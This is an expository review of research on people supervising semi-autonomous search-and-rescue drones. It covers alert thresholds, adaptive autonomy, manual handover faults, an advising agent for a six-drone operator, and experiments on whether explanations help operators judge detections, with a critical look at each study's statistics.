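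A second drone may also carry a flotation device to the victim. The tracking drone compares the expected delivery time with the boat's expected arrival time. The boat's crew can correct the arrival estimate, and the incident commander can judge from the video whether the victim is conscious, trapped under branches or already safe on a rock.

The project's earlier designs did not always separate the two commanders' jobs. In *Human-Drone Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Cohorts of Collaborating Drones* (Cleland-Huang and Agrawal, 2020), the incident commander defines the search area, watches the video, confirms the victim and alerts the rescue team. A project poster, *Interactive Human Drone Partnerships for Emergency Response*, includes a mock screen with the alert "victim found" and the action "Dispatch boat". A hurried commander using such a screen could confirm the detection and send a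 crew with a single press.

Requiring two confirmations makes the boat less likely to go out for a false alarm, but it also creates two chances to reject a real victim. Suppose the drone commander and the incident commander each accept 95% of real victims and 20% of false alarms (both numbers are invented). If they judge independently, the boat goes out for about 90% of the detected victims and only 4% of the false alarms. If the incident commander just trusts the drone commander, the figures stay at 95% and 20%, and the second confirmation only adds delay. The incident commander therefore needs to see the image, and preferably a second image from another angle.

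### Late, wrong and missing answers

The scenario sets no time limit for the drone commander's answer. If the drone is already following the victim, a late answer only delays the boat, but a drone that is waiting for permission can soon lose sight of the victim.

*Psych-Occlusion* (Russell Bernal, Cleland-Huang and Scheirer, 2024), a study of how well people find partly hidden persons in aerial images, reports that one image taken from a height of 30 metres covers about 2,500 square metres. If that area is a square with sides of about 50 metres and the drone hovers, a person floating downstream at one metre a second from the middle of the image leaves it after about 25 seconds.

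The drone commander recalls the other drones after a confirmation, so if a floating log is wrongly confirmed as a person, nobody searches the rest of the river while the boat travels to the log. The scenario assumes a single victim. If two people were in the water, correctly confirming the first would end the search for the second. The commander could avoid both problems by leaving the other drones in the air until the boat's crew has reached the person.

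When the drone commander rejects a sighting, the system passes the rejection to all the drones. This could spare the commander from reviewing the same false sighting repeatedly, but a mistaken rejection could stop another drone from reporting a real victim. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest using this feedback to retrain the detector, so mistakes could affect later missions. A commander who is unsure should ask for more images instead of guessing.

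If no one answers, a drone that is already tracking continues until its battery runs low. It then looks for a replacement among the other drones before flying home. A person can choose a different replacement or forbid the return. The researchers discussed another plan with the US Navy for sailors who fall overboard. If no other drone or rescuer is near, a floating drone would stay with the victim until its battery fails, then land on the water and serve as a beacon.

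A drone that needs permission to track has no such fallback. One remedy would be to let it start tracking if no one answers within, say, ten seconds. The commander could still order it to stop.

### How the designers specify each contact

Agrawal and colleagues wrote 17 questions for designers to work through with emergency responders. The questions cover four kinds of interaction between people and drones: sharing information, giving feedback or commands, explaining a drone's behaviour, and raising or lowering its autonomy. For each interaction, the designers record what triggers it, what information it requires, how the drone responds, and which permissions apply.

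The answers go into a model that distinguishes three ways a person can intervene. A firefighter can supply information, for example that victims often get caught at a particular obstruction, and let the drones change their own search plan. A commander can change a permission, such as whether a drone may track without asking, or issue a direct command. In the low-battery case, the tracking drone looks for a replacement autonomously, and the commander overrides it with a direct command by choosing a particular drone.

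This makes it harder for designers to leave a decision unassigned by accident. But none of the 17 questions covers how long a drone should wait for an answer, which may be why the river scenario has no time limit. The researchers tested the questions only on their own material, answering them from notes of earlier meetings with firefighters.

### When a drone may act without permission

A fixed autonomy setting suits some conditions better than others. In *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021) propose that each drone should adjust its autonomy during the flight, using rules based on the detector's confidence score and a separate estimate of whether the detector is reliable in the present surroundings.

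| Confidence score | Detector seems reliable here | Detector seems unreliable here |
|---|---|---|
| Above the detection threshold | Drone tracks at once and notifies the operator | Drone sends a high-priority alert and asks permission to track |
| Between the alert and detection thresholds | Drone sends a low-priority alert and continues its task | Drone sends a low-priority alert and continues its task |
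| Below the alert threshold | No alert | No alert |

In one example, a drone detects a possible victim in a snowy river with a score of 0.43. This is above the detection threshold of 0.4, so the drone would normally start tracking. But the detector's training pictures included too little snow, so the drone asks the operator first. The operator can confirm the sighting, reject it or ask for more images.

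The reliability estimate comes from two calculations. In the first, the software runs the detector several times on the same image, each time with a random part of the neural network switched off. If the results vary widely, the detector is uncertain. The second calculation allows for camera noise. The software also ignores brief fluctuations so that the drone does not keep switching between asking for confirmation and acting on its own.

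The second calculation compares the present conditions, such as the weather, light and camera angle, with those in the training pictures. A detector can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never met, so the first calculation alone may not reveal the problem. Abraham and colleagues describe the expected performance as

TPR(*f* | **X**) = *F*ₘ(*F*ₙ⁻¹(*f* | **X**) | **X**)

Here **X** stands for the conditions, *f* is an accepted rate of false matches, and TPR is the share of true matches the system finds at that rate. *F*ₘ and *F*ₙ are the cumulative distributions of the scores for true and false matches. The inner part gives the cut-off that lets through a share *f* of the false matches under **X**, and the outer part gives the share of true matches that pass it. If TPR is much lower in snow than in sunshine, the drone should ask for help more often in snow.

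The bottom row of the table shows a weakness in the proposal. Snow may lower a real victim's score below the alert threshold, and then the operator receives no alert, even if the detector seems unreliable. Lowering the threshold whenever reliability drops would address this but would cause more false alarms.

Another difficulty arises when several drones request help at once. Abraham and colleagues would send the most important requests to the operator and let the other drones act on their own best estimates until the operator is free. Some drones would then act without confirmation exactly when their detectors are least reliable, which may be acceptable for tracking but not for sending a boat. The next section covers how an operator copes with a queue of alerts.

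Earlier research that Agrawal and colleagues cite also found that frequent changes in the machines' autonomy reduced situation awareness, because operators had to keep working out what the machines would do next. Abraham and colleagues left the thresholds and the complete system for later testing, so it is unclear whether better-chosen requests would make up for this loss of awareness.

### Designing the display with firefighters

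In *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships* (2020), Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues gave emergency responders cards describing nine ways a display can damage situation awareness, to help them take a fuller part in the design. Two members of the South Bend Fire Department co-wrote the paper. The study produced a display design but did not measure whether it improves searches.

During four months of joint work, the firefighters ruled out voice commands because sirens, radio traffic and drone motors would drown out speech. They also ruled out gestures, which work at close range but are too prone to error. The map shows bad weather and prohibited airspace, and users can request an explanation of a drone's unusual behaviour, such as flying at 10 metres because visibility is poor. When a drone found a victim, the firefighters wanted to give that victim all their attention.

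The same researchers later worked on augmented reality in *RescueAR* (2021). A separate project, *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024), used an interactive system of two drones in two real-life firefighting exercises, which are much closer to an emergency than a design meeting is.

### Operators who believed a mistaken drone

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested how well people understand drones that explain their decisions. They first showed recorded missions to 26 students from a drone software course. When several events happened together, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. The researchers then shortened the messages on the map and put the explanation and the relevant video frames in one box. They left out this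 box when a drone's confidence was high.

For the main study, 78 crowd workers without drone experience each watched one of five recorded simulations, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds. After a drone had explained its behaviour, the researchers paused the recording and asked participants what was happening.

In one recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experts believed a person was there. Most of the crowd workers knew what the drone was doing, but on average they correctly answered only 23% of the questions about the actual state of the mission. In another recording, where a drone correctly reported mist, the average was 62.5%.

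These results cast doubt on human confirmation because the experts made the mistake that a drone commander is supposed to prevent. Telling people to check the video may not be enough, since 81% of the crowd workers who saw the false person looked at the video or mentioned wanting to. This recording also drew most of the complaints about objects being hard to recognise, so a sharper or closer image might have helped more than another explanation.

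The false detection of a person also exposed a flaw in the display's rule for when to show detailed explanations. Because the drone's confidence was high, the display omitted the box with the evidence, although high-confidence mistakes are the ones operators most need to catch. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend giving priority to uncertain decisions and to those with serious consequences. Under the second criterion, the display would show the evidence for a suspected victim even when the detector's score is high.

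Two recordings showed one drone correctly detecting a person while another wrongly reported mist. When the explanations were short, 64% of the crowd workers understood both events and the drones' reactions, compared with 48% when the explanations were detailed. This is only weak evidence for short messages, because the 78 people were spread over five recordings. Each group had about 16 members, so the gap is two or three people.

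Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment cannot establish this, because no group watched the same mistake without an explanation. The recordings also differed in what the drone reported, not only in whether it was right. It mistakenly reported a person and correctly reported mist, and a person may be harder to verify than mist.

Workload was a poor indicator of performance. The recording with the false person had the lowest median score of the five on the NASA questionnaire, 66 without the question on physical effort, although the crowd workers understood this mission worst. An operator who accepts a mistake without noticing it may find the job fairly easy. The two recordings with simultaneous events, one of them false, had median scores of 86 and 84.5.

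The participants watched recordings and could not ask for another image or take control of the drone. A real commander could do both, but would face the consequences of a wrong answer and might have to watch for hours instead of 90 seconds.

### When a pilot takes over

A commander who doubts an image may want a pilot to fly the drone closer by hand, but handing control from the software to the pilot can cause an accident. Cleland-Huang and Agrawal describe a crash that happened because the throttle on the handheld controller was in the wrong position during the handover. A pilot may also not know which way a distant drone is facing, so pushing the stick forward could send it in any direction. Cleland-Huang and Agrawal suggest that the software turn the drone to face the same way as the pilot before the handover.

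Another incident, in spring 2023, led to a systematic search for such problems. A drone crossed its geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted flying area, and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. Nobody had configured what the drone should do at the boundary, and the pilot had left the throttle slightly above the middle position. The pilot lost track of where the drone was going and reacted too late.

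In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2023) adapted fuzzing to test their own multi-drone system. Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a program tries many varied inputs to provoke failures. They varied the flight mode, the throttle position, the wind, the geofence settings and the moment when the pilot acts, which gave about 160,000 possible combinations. They ran 700 of these in a simulator with software in place of the pilot, sorted the results into nine groups and chose 29 tests to repeat with a real person controlling a simulated drone.

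Four researchers reviewed the 29 flights and judged 19 to be problematic. They had deliberately picked abnormal and borderline cases, so this proportion is not a failure rate for ordinary flights. The reviewers disagreed at first about 12 of the flights, which shows how hard it is to define a correct response to a human mistake. In three tests, for example, a pilot pressed the switch that stops the motors. One drone landed immediately, as intended. Another flew back to its starting point. In the last test, the pilot's and autopilot's commands conflicted until the drone crashed.

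The throttle problem was a design fault. The flight software required the throttle to be fully down before take-off, but a pilot who takes over in the air needs it in the middle, or the drone drops. Pilots therefore had to move it during take-off while watching several drones, and under that stress they often set it slightly wrong. The researchers considered a reminder but decided instead to change the software so that the drone can take off with the throttle in the middle. They also added a warning for when the pilot later leaves the throttle anywhere else.

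Other tests revealed a switch position that made the drone stop responding to the handheld controller, and mode changes that the pilot was not told about. In one simulated flight, the pilot switched modes while the drone was climbing, and it kept climbing to a height of 377 metres.

Only one or two of the repairs had been tested in the field when Chambers and colleagues published their results. Simulation cannot replace such tests. For months, a fault had appeared in about one of every seven of the group's real take-offs but never in the simulator.

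It may be safest to confirm a sighting without handing control of the drone to a person. If the commander asks for a picture from a lower height and the software flies the drone there, nobody has to find the right throttle position while also deciding whether a shape in the water is a person. Manual control is then reserved for malfunctions and manoeuvres the software can't perform. Handover within a larger fleet raises further problems, which a later section covers.

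### How well people find someone who is half hidden

Even a well-designed alert is useful only if the operator can recognise the person in the picture. For *Psych-Occlusion*, Russell Bernal and colleagues used images from NOMAD, a collection of aerial pictures of 100 actors. A drone filmed the actors from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 metres, and labels show how much of each person is visible on a ten-level scale.

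Crowd workers completed 500 surveys of 13 pictures each. Ten pictures varied in distance and visibility, and three were easy ones to check attention. The researchers told workers that every picture contained a person. Workers searched with an on-screen magnifying glass, placed it over the person and pressed a key. They had to pass a practice round first, and the researchers rejected surveys that showed careless searching.

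People did worse as the distance grew and as more of the body was hidden. At 30 metres they took about 18 seconds to find the person, while a detector can process an image in less than a tenth of a second. At 18 seconds per image, and with no overlap between images, someone could examine about half a square kilometre an hour, which is also the area a single drone covers with Nilsen's thermal search pattern. One person without a detector could therefore just about keep up with one drone but would fall behind with two.

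Actual searching would probably be slower, because a searcher has to examine the whole of an empty picture before moving on, whereas a worker in the experiment could stop after finding the person. The experiment had no empty pictures, so it also doesn't measure how often people see someone who isn't there. It doesn't directly measure confirmation either, in which the detector has already marked a place and the operator only has to judge it. Confirmation should be easier than searching the whole picture, but an operator cannot assume that a person is there.

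The main accuracy score was also lenient. It counted a person as found if a worker's magnifying glass overlapped the box around them at all. This makes sense for a rescue, where a rough position is enough to send a drone back, but some of the successes may have been lucky placements.

Russell Bernal and colleagues then used the human results to train a detector. During training, the software penalises the detector for placing the centre of its box at a distance *d* from the centre of the person:

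penalty = 1 − exp(−*d*² / 2σ²), where σ = 100 − human accuracy in per cent

The penalty for a given error is therefore smaller on pictures that human viewers also find hard. If viewers find 90% of the people at a given distance and visibility, σ is 10, and an error of 10 pixels gives a penalty of 0.39. If they find only 50%, σ is 50 and the same error gives a penalty of 0.02. The complete training formula combines this penalty with the detector's usual one, so that the detector first learns roughly where the person is and then how to draw a tighter box.

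The change improved detection mainly at 70 metres and did not harm it at shorter distances. Beyond 10 metres, however, the detector still performed too poorly to be useful when less than half of the person was visible. People lying under bushes or holding on to tree roots in a river may well be that hard to see.

This suggests dividing the work by terrain. The detector can scan open water and fields, while a person watches the video from wooded banks, where a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nobody is there. To improve the picture before anyone has to judge it, Russell Bernal and colleagues propose combining successive video frames, since a person often stays in view for several seconds, and sending a drone lower after a weak detection. The closer picture may show that the object is a log, without interrupting the commander, or show enough of a person for the commander to confirm the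 detection.

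## One operator, six drones and two alert thresholds in a simulated search

A drone can take a second look at a weak detection before a person has to judge it. Hodaya Barr and colleagues at Bar-Ilan University in Israel built this into a simulated search in which one person supervises six drones. Their paper, *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, also describes software that suggests what the operator should do next and an experiment that tested whether the suggestions help.

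The search takes place in a simulated town with buildings, parks, playgrounds, wind and moving trees. The software divides the town into 25 to 50 sub-areas and assigns them to the drones. The drones fly over their sub-areas in parallel lines while a detector searches the camera images for people. The researchers trained the detector on HERIDAL and then on images from the simulation. The detector was unreliable in early tests, so the operator has to approve every suspected person.

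### What the two thresholds cost

If the detector's confidence score is above the high threshold, the drone stops, sends an alert and waits for the operator. If the score is only above the low threshold, the drone scans around the object again and sends an alert that expires after a set time. The operator can check this alert if there is time. If the second scan produces a score above the high threshold, the drone upgrades the alert and waits. Otherwise it drops the detection and continues its search.

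| Score | Cost in drone time | Cost in operator time | How the team can miss a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high threshold | The drone hovers until the operator answers | Every alert needs an answer | The operator rejects a real person |
| Between the thresholds | The drone spends time on a second scan | None, unless the operator chooses to look | The score stays low and the alert expires unseen |
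| Below the low threshold | None | None | The operator never gets an alert |

An invented example shows how people in the middle row can be found or missed. Suppose that 60% of the people in view score above the high threshold, 30% score between the two thresholds, and 10% score below both. If the second scan raises half of the middle group above the high threshold, alerts for 75% of the people stay open until the operator answers. Alerts for another 15% expire if the operator doesn't open them in time.

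Suppose also that the detector marks 100 empty places during the mission, 20 above the high threshold and 80 between the two, and that the second scan leads to alerts for 10 of the 80. At 15 seconds each, the operator would spend seven and a half minutes answering 30 false alarms. With a single threshold at the lower level, the operator would get alerts for 90% of the people but also all 100 false alarms, which would take 25 minutes to answer, longer than the 20-minute missions in the experiment.

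The second scan works best when the first image was poor by chance, for example because a branch moved in front of the person. It helps less when a roof or a dense tree hides the person from every nearby position. The drone then drops the detection, and the team may treat the sub-area as searched. The team could easily guard against this by saving the images from expired alerts and having someone review them after the flight.

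The operator sets both thresholds and the drones' height and speed for areas of low, medium and high difficulty. In the experiment, people had five minutes before each mission to choose these settings or accept the defaults.

### When alerts arrive faster than answers

Whether one operator can keep up depends on how often alerts arrive and how long each takes to handle. If *λ* alerts arrive per minute and each takes *s* minutes, they take up a share *λs* of the operator's time. When *λs* is greater than 1, the queue grows by *λ* − 1/*s* alerts per minute.

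Suppose, with invented numbers, that three alerts arrive every minute. If each takes the operator 15 seconds to handle, alerts take up 75% of the operator's time, leaving 15 seconds a minute for other work such as reading messages and changing settings. If each takes 25 seconds instead, the operator can handle only 2.4 a minute, so the queue grows by 0.6 a minute and reaches 12 alerts after 20 minutes.

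In the Bar-Ilan system, one effect of the delay would be that drones hover while they wait for an answer. A waiting drone does not search, so it sends no further alerts. If each of the six drones waits on one alert at a time, the queue of high-confidence alerts cannot exceed six.

Six flying drones produce three alerts a minute, so each drone flies for an average of two minutes between alerts. If every alert stops a drone, an operator who needs 25 seconds per alert can release at most 2.4 drones a minute. On average, then, no more than 2.4 × 2 = 4.8 drones are flying, and at least a fifth of the fleet is standing still. The operator sees only a short list of alerts and may not notice how much the search has slowed.

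Letting alerts expire keeps the queue short without stopping the drones for long, but the operator may miss a real detection. Raising the high threshold also reduces stops, but the system may treat more real people as weak detections. The best setting therefore depends on the operator's speed as well as the terrain.

### An agent that suggests the next action

Choosing among open alerts, new settings and stuck drones adds to the operator's work. The Bar-Ilan group's advising agent is a program that ranks the possible actions and shows the operator up to three suggestions, which the operator can ignore. Rosenfeld, Agmon and colleagues had already reported in *Intelligent Agent Supporting Human-Multi-Robot Team Collaboration* (2015) that an earlier agent improved both team performance and operators' satisfaction. That earlier research used ground robots and estimated the value of an action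 in simulations where the robots never broke down or needed help. Barr and colleagues wanted estimates that allowed for breakdowns and for the operator's delays and mistakes.

The researchers began with recordings of people who ran the search without advice. For each recording, the software measured how long the operator took for each kind of action and how often they judged detections correctly. It then replayed the mission many times with a simulated operator of the same speed and accuracy. The simulated operator started with the person's original settings and repeated their later changes at about the same times. In some runs, the software also made a random change to the settings after ten minutes.

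The researchers generated about 1,000 synthetic runs from eight recorded ones. To check the method, they made six synthetic runs from each of ten other recordings and grouped similar runs together. The grouping placed 58 of the 60 synthetic runs with the recording they came from.

The next step was to train a model to predict how well a mission would go from any given moment. Finding a person is a rare event, so a score based only on finds would be zero for most of the mission and would give the model little to learn from. The researchers therefore used a broader score:

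*U*(*s*) = *w*₀*R̄*(*s*) + *w*₁*ψ*₁(*s*) + … + *w*ₘ*ψ*ₘ(*s*)

Here *s* is the state of the mission, and *R̄* is the total reward from that moment to the end, with later rewards counting for less. The *ψ* terms are other measures of how good the search is. The researchers considered several, including the area scanned, the average wait for an alert, and the number of alerts compared with the number the operator can handle. The weights *w* set how much each term counts.

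The researchers used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They tested it on a fifth of the data, and its average error was 0.55 on a scale from 1 to 22, about half that of the neural network they also tried. If synthetic runs based on the same person appeared in both the training and test data, the error would probably be larger for someone new.

During a mission, the agent estimates the state that would follow each possible action, and the model scores that state. These actions include answering an alert, changing a threshold, reclassifying a sub-area as more difficult and checking a drone that has stopped making progress. The agent ranks the actions again at regular intervals and whenever a new alert arrives, leaving out any with a negative estimated value.

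The researchers kept the calculation fast by leaving out what the drones would find while the operator was busy. The agent also can't interpret the intelligence messages that sometimes arrive with clues about where people might be, so the operator has to decide what they mean for the search.

In a preliminary experiment, the screen had one tab for alerts from the drones and another for messages from the agent. Operators felt pressed to respond to the drone alerts and often missed important advice from the agent. The researchers then combined the tabs into one list, with drone alerts in green and agent messages in orange.

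### Why raising the thresholds found more people

The researchers also tested the advice about thresholds. They generated 30 more synthetic runs from each of the eight recordings. In ten of these the thresholds stayed the same, in ten both rose halfway through, and in ten both fell. For five of the eight operators, raising the thresholds led to the most people found on average, while for the other three, leaving them unchanged was best.

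A low alert threshold suits a reviewer who can spend an extra hour on a batch of photographs, but an operator with six drones and 20 minutes does not have that time. Each extra false alarm can delay the operator's response to a real detection and keep a drone from scanning new ground, so the operator may find more people if the detector reports fewer possible ones.

This result depends on the simulated people being about as visible as real victims. If a missing person is muddy and half covered by leaves, a higher threshold could remove the only detection of them, even while it helps the team find more people who are easy to see.

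The model never recommended lowering the thresholds for the five operators who did best with higher ones, but it recommended raising them in only 11% of the states. In the other 89%, it recommended answering a detection alert. Barr and colleagues call the model robust because it avoided bad advice, but a model that nearly always recommended answering the next alert would also do well on that test.

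### Late answers to malfunction alerts

Drones in the simulation sometimes break down or get stuck, and the operator may have to fly them free by hand. Barr and colleagues report that operators who took longer to deal with malfunction alerts usually found fewer people.

Part of the reason is lost flying time. Six drones have 120 minutes of flying time between them in a 20-minute mission, so a drone that is stuck for five minutes wastes about 4% of it. But an operator who is already overwhelmed is likely both to answer late and to find fewer people, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm the delay itself causes. The comparison is also based on the small set of recorded runs. Researchers could separate the two explanations by delaying the malfunction alerts by random amounts and comparing the results.

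The paper is inconsistent about which alerts the agent puts first. It says the ranking favours malfunction alerts, but also that detection alerts take priority when two actions have the same estimated value. The difference matters when one drone is stuck and another is hovering over a possible victim. Answering the detection first seems right if it takes 15 seconds, because that delay matters little for the stuck drone and the victim may need help at once.

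A drone that is stuck but sends no alert is harder to notice. The agent looks for drones that are not making progress and tells the operator about them. Participants generally liked these messages.

In an Israeli study of experienced military operators, a better display made this kind of monitoring much faster. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016), five operators first compared numbers on a screen with a paper checklist. They took five minutes to check one aircraft and about three minutes to notice that an aircraft had left its route. After the researchers added automatic fault warnings, a single status icon for each aircraft on the map and an alert for leaving the route, operators noticed faults and wrong routes in about five seconds.

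With these aids, one person could monitor up to 15 aircraft efficiently, while operators of an earlier version felt they were losing control when the 17th was added. Practice may explain some of the gain, since the same five people tried every version in turn. Finding the cause of a fault took 13 minutes on average. After the researchers added graphs of how each reading had changed, it took less than five minutes in 95% of cases. But the graphs took up attention, and operators who used them could monitor only about ten aircraft.

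### The experiment with the advising agent

Forty people took part in the Bar-Ilan experiments in two batches. The first batch searched without the agent and supplied the recordings, and the second searched both with and without it. Most participants were computer science students or worked in the technology industry, and all had some experience with video games. Their average age was 28.

Barr and colleagues don't give the size of each batch, but the second probably had about 20 people, because half of it flew each scenario without the agent and one scenario produced ten such runs. That leaves about 20 for the first batch, but only eight of its runs appear in the threshold test. The test included only operators who had found at least one person, so either many of the others found nobody or the researchers left out runs for another reason.

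Each person in the second batch completed four scenarios in the same order, in two sessions. Half had the agent for the first two scenarios, and half had it for the last two. This spreads the effects of practice and scenario difficulty across both conditions. But someone who starts with the agent may learn from it when to change the settings and keep doing so without it, which would make the agent look less useful than it is.

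Each scenario lasted 20 minutes and contained 18 to 20 people to find. With the agent, operators found 20% more people (for example, 12 instead of 10) and scanned 26.2% more of the area.

The evidence that the agent increased the number of people found is weaker than the evidence that it increased the area scanned. Both results come from one-sided tests, which test only for an improvement. The *p*-value, the probability of an improvement at least as large as the one observed if the agent had no effect, was 0.04 for people found and 0.002 for area scanned. A two-sided test, which also tests for harm, would double these to 0.08 and 0.004. At the usual significance level of 0.05, the increase in area scanned would still be significant, but the increase in people found would not.

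A one-sided test is reasonable when harm is impossible or would not matter, but this agent adds messages to an already crowded list, and bad advice could distract an operator from a victim. The two-sided p-values are therefore the better guide, although 0.08 is still some evidence of a benefit.

The agent probably helped mainly by keeping the drones searching. Operators changed the settings or the difficulty of an area 6.75 times per mission with the agent and 2.25 times without it. The agent directly prompted 4.25 of the 6.75 changes, so operators made about as many on their own in both conditions. The number of people found rose slightly less than the area scanned, so finds per unit of area fell by about 5%. That small drop may be chance, but these figures give no evidence that operators became better at judging the images.

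Barr and colleagues do not report how many false alarms the operators approved or how many real people they rejected in this comparison. Participants earned $16 plus 15 cents for each person they found, and the paper mentions no penalty for approving a rock, so participants had a reason to approve alerts they were unsure about. The experiment shows that the combined team covered more ground and probably found more people, but without the error counts it does not show how well human confirmation filtered the alerts.

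Operators usually followed the agent's recommendations. This helped when the advice was good, but the researchers did not test what happens when it is bad. There is some reason to worry, because experts in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study believed a drone that was wrong. A fair test would include a few harmful suggestions and count how often operators rejected them.

Real searches would also be harder. The detector had trained on images from the same simulation, and a mission with about 20 people in a small town produces finds far more often than a search for one hiker, which may go on for hours without success. The researchers did test the agent on new ground, recording the first batch in one half of the town and running the tests in the other. The paper reports no tests with real drones. Kraus's *Curriculum Vitae* lists an Israeli government grant, running from 2025 to 2027, for an assisting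 agent for a drone team, so the project is continuing.

### Did the agent add to the workload?

After each session, the operators completed the NASA-TLX questionnaire. Their average workload score was 57.52 with the agent and 58.94 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. Barr and colleagues say this supports their hypothesis that the agent does not substantially change the mental demands on the operator.

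That conclusion is too strong, because a small experiment can easily fail to detect a real difference. Suppose that 20 people each rate both conditions and the standard deviation of their individual differences is 15 points (an invented figure). The standard error is then 15/√20, or about 3.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the agent's effect on workload runs from a reduction of 8.4 points to an increase of 5.6. The data would be consistent with a useful reduction, no change or a noticeable increase.

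To show that the workload is practically the same, researchers would first have to decide how large a difference matters, for example five points, and then test enough participants to rule out larger differences in either direction. The paper gives no such limit and no confidence interval.

The separate ratings varied more than the total. Mental demand fell from 60.14 to 58.23 with the agent, while time pressure hardly changed. Physical demand rose from 22.26 to 28.44. The performance rating, where a lower number normally means people think they did better, fell from 54.55 to 48.67.

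The printed weights for these ratings also contain an error. They come from the questionnaire's 15 pairwise comparisons, so they should add up to 15, but the weights for the condition without the agent add up to 15.97. If the same error entered the overall scores, it could exceed the 1.42-point difference between them.

Participants thought they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with the agent and 6.83 without it. The one-sided *p*-value was 0.039, or about 0.08 in a two-sided test. These estimates are guesses by people who had only managed six drones in this simulation.

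### Why experienced operators struggled with three drones

In another of their studies, Porat and colleagues gave ten experienced military operators three drones each. Seven had difficulties and quit before the scenarios ended, and only three completed them with some success. The students who could handle six drones had a very different job.

| | Porat and colleagues | Barr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
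| Drones per operator | 3 | 6 |
| Task | Guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline | Find people in a town |
| Who watches the video | The operator | Mainly the detector |
| If the operator is slow | An event may pass unseen | The drone waits after a strong detection |
| Length | 4 minutes, with 8 events | 20 minutes, with 18 to 20 people to find |

The military operators had to understand live video from three places at once. They could lock a camera onto a vehicle, but only after noticing it. In the Bar-Ilan simulation, an operator could deal with one picture at a time and let the other drones continue or wait. This lets one person supervise more drones, but the operator will probably overlook anyone the detector misses. The screen shows a small live picture from each drone, and operators can report a person without an alert, but an operator busy answering alerts has little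 time to watch six pictures.

Porat and colleagues later gave operators a simpler task and better tools. Operators watched one building and reported the vehicles that entered or left, and they could make a camera follow a drawn path or jump between chosen points. One person with three drones missed 3% of the vehicles, while a team of three people missed 1%. With four drones, single operators felt lost, and some ignored one of the video feeds.

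In *To Swarm or Not to Swarm*, Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of controlling 20 drones in a simulated search at sea. Participants either planned a route for each drone, assigned areas to the whole group, or could do both. They found more objects, with a much lower workload, when they assigned areas than when they planned separate routes. Having both options was less work than planning every route, but participants found fewer objects than when they only assigned areas, partly because they also had to choose between the two methods.

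The Bar-Ilan operators had a similar mix of tasks, since the software assigned search areas but the operators could reassign drones or fly them by hand. Barr and colleagues tested only fleets of six, so their results do not show whether the same people would have found more with four drones, or whether a second operator would have helped more than the agent did.

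## Whether explanations and headset markers help operators judge alerts

Barr and colleagues counted the people their operators found, but not the correct detections the operators rejected. Two researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark counted such rejections in a small 2023 experiment to test whether operators judge alerts better when the software explains what it has detected. The experiment was part of HERD, a project on how one person can direct a swarm of drones.

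### Eight people and a hundred alerts

Participants opened a website that showed five simulated drones crossing a map. Whenever a drone reported something, a pin appeared at its position. Clicking the pin opened a photograph with a red box around the object, next to a description of the missing person's age, sex, height, hair and clothes. Participants then pressed "Mark for Inspection" or "Ignore". They did not fly the drones, because the researchers thought judging alerts should be a separate job.

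In half of the runs, the page also explained the detection by giving the object's type (human, clothing or trash), its colours, and a confidence score between 50% and 99%. The shade of the map pins indicated the score. Instead of using a real detector, the researchers drew the boxes by hand on photographs from the north of Jutland and chose the scores themselves. They included ten deliberate mistakes, such as a box around a tree trunk.

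Each participant did four runs of two and a half minutes, two with 15 alerts and two with 35. To score the answers, the two researchers separately judged whether each of the 100 alerts deserved an inspection. They agreed that 28 did and 36 did not, and labelled the other 36 ambiguous. Thirteen people registered, and eight, all men, finished. Of those eight, five worked for the Danish Emergency Management Agency, one worked for a search drone manufacturer, and two came from an online group for professional drone pilots.

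| | Without explanations | With explanations | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per alert | 3.83 s | 3.71 s | 0.74 |
| Alerts wrongly ignored | about 23% | about 44% | 0.052 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 54.2 | 48.5 | 0.063 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The researchers analysed the square roots of the error rates, so each percentage in the middle row is the square of an average square root, which is slightly lower than the ordinary average would be.

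The number of alerts had a clearer effect than the explanations. With 35 alerts instead of 15, participants spent 3.2 seconds on each alert instead of 4.3, and their workload score rose from 45 to 58. They also wrongly ignored more alerts, about 41% compared with 25%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

All eight participants nevertheless preferred the alerts with explanations, and they rated the confidence score as the most useful part. One wrote that he trusted the score quite a lot. Some probably misunderstood it. A score of 95% next to "clothing" meant the object was almost certainly clothing, not that it belonged to the missing person. The researchers suggest replacing the confidence score with a score for how well the object matches the description, but they worry that operators might then compare the alert's text with the description and stop looking at the photograph.

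### What eight people can show

An experiment of this size can reveal large effects, such as the effect of more alerts on speed, but can't rule out moderate ones. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of explanations on response time that runs from 0.9 seconds faster to 0.7 seconds slower. Either extreme would be a big change for alerts that take less than four seconds. For workload, the interval runs from a 12-point reduction to practically no change.

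The most worrying result is that explanations may have almost doubled the number of wrongly ignored alerts. Workload scores were also lower, so explanations may make decisions feel easier without making them more accurate. This fits a pattern from Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment, in which people found the mission they understood worst the least demanding.

But the photographs could also have caused the difference. Each of the four runs used a different set, so participants never judged the same photograph with and without an explanation. In the low-load runs, photographs with explanations had on average a third fewer pixels than those without. Individual photographs also mattered. In one run, six of the eight participants had an error rate of exactly 20%, or one mistake in five, on the alerts they should have ignored. They may all have misjudged the same photograph.

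A better experiment would show each photograph with an explanation to half of the participants and without one to the other half. Until someone runs that experiment with more people, the fairest reading is that these explanations brought no measurable gain and may have done harm. An earlier meta-analysis, which the Aalborg researchers cite, also found no significant difference between people who had help from an AI and people who also received explanations from it.

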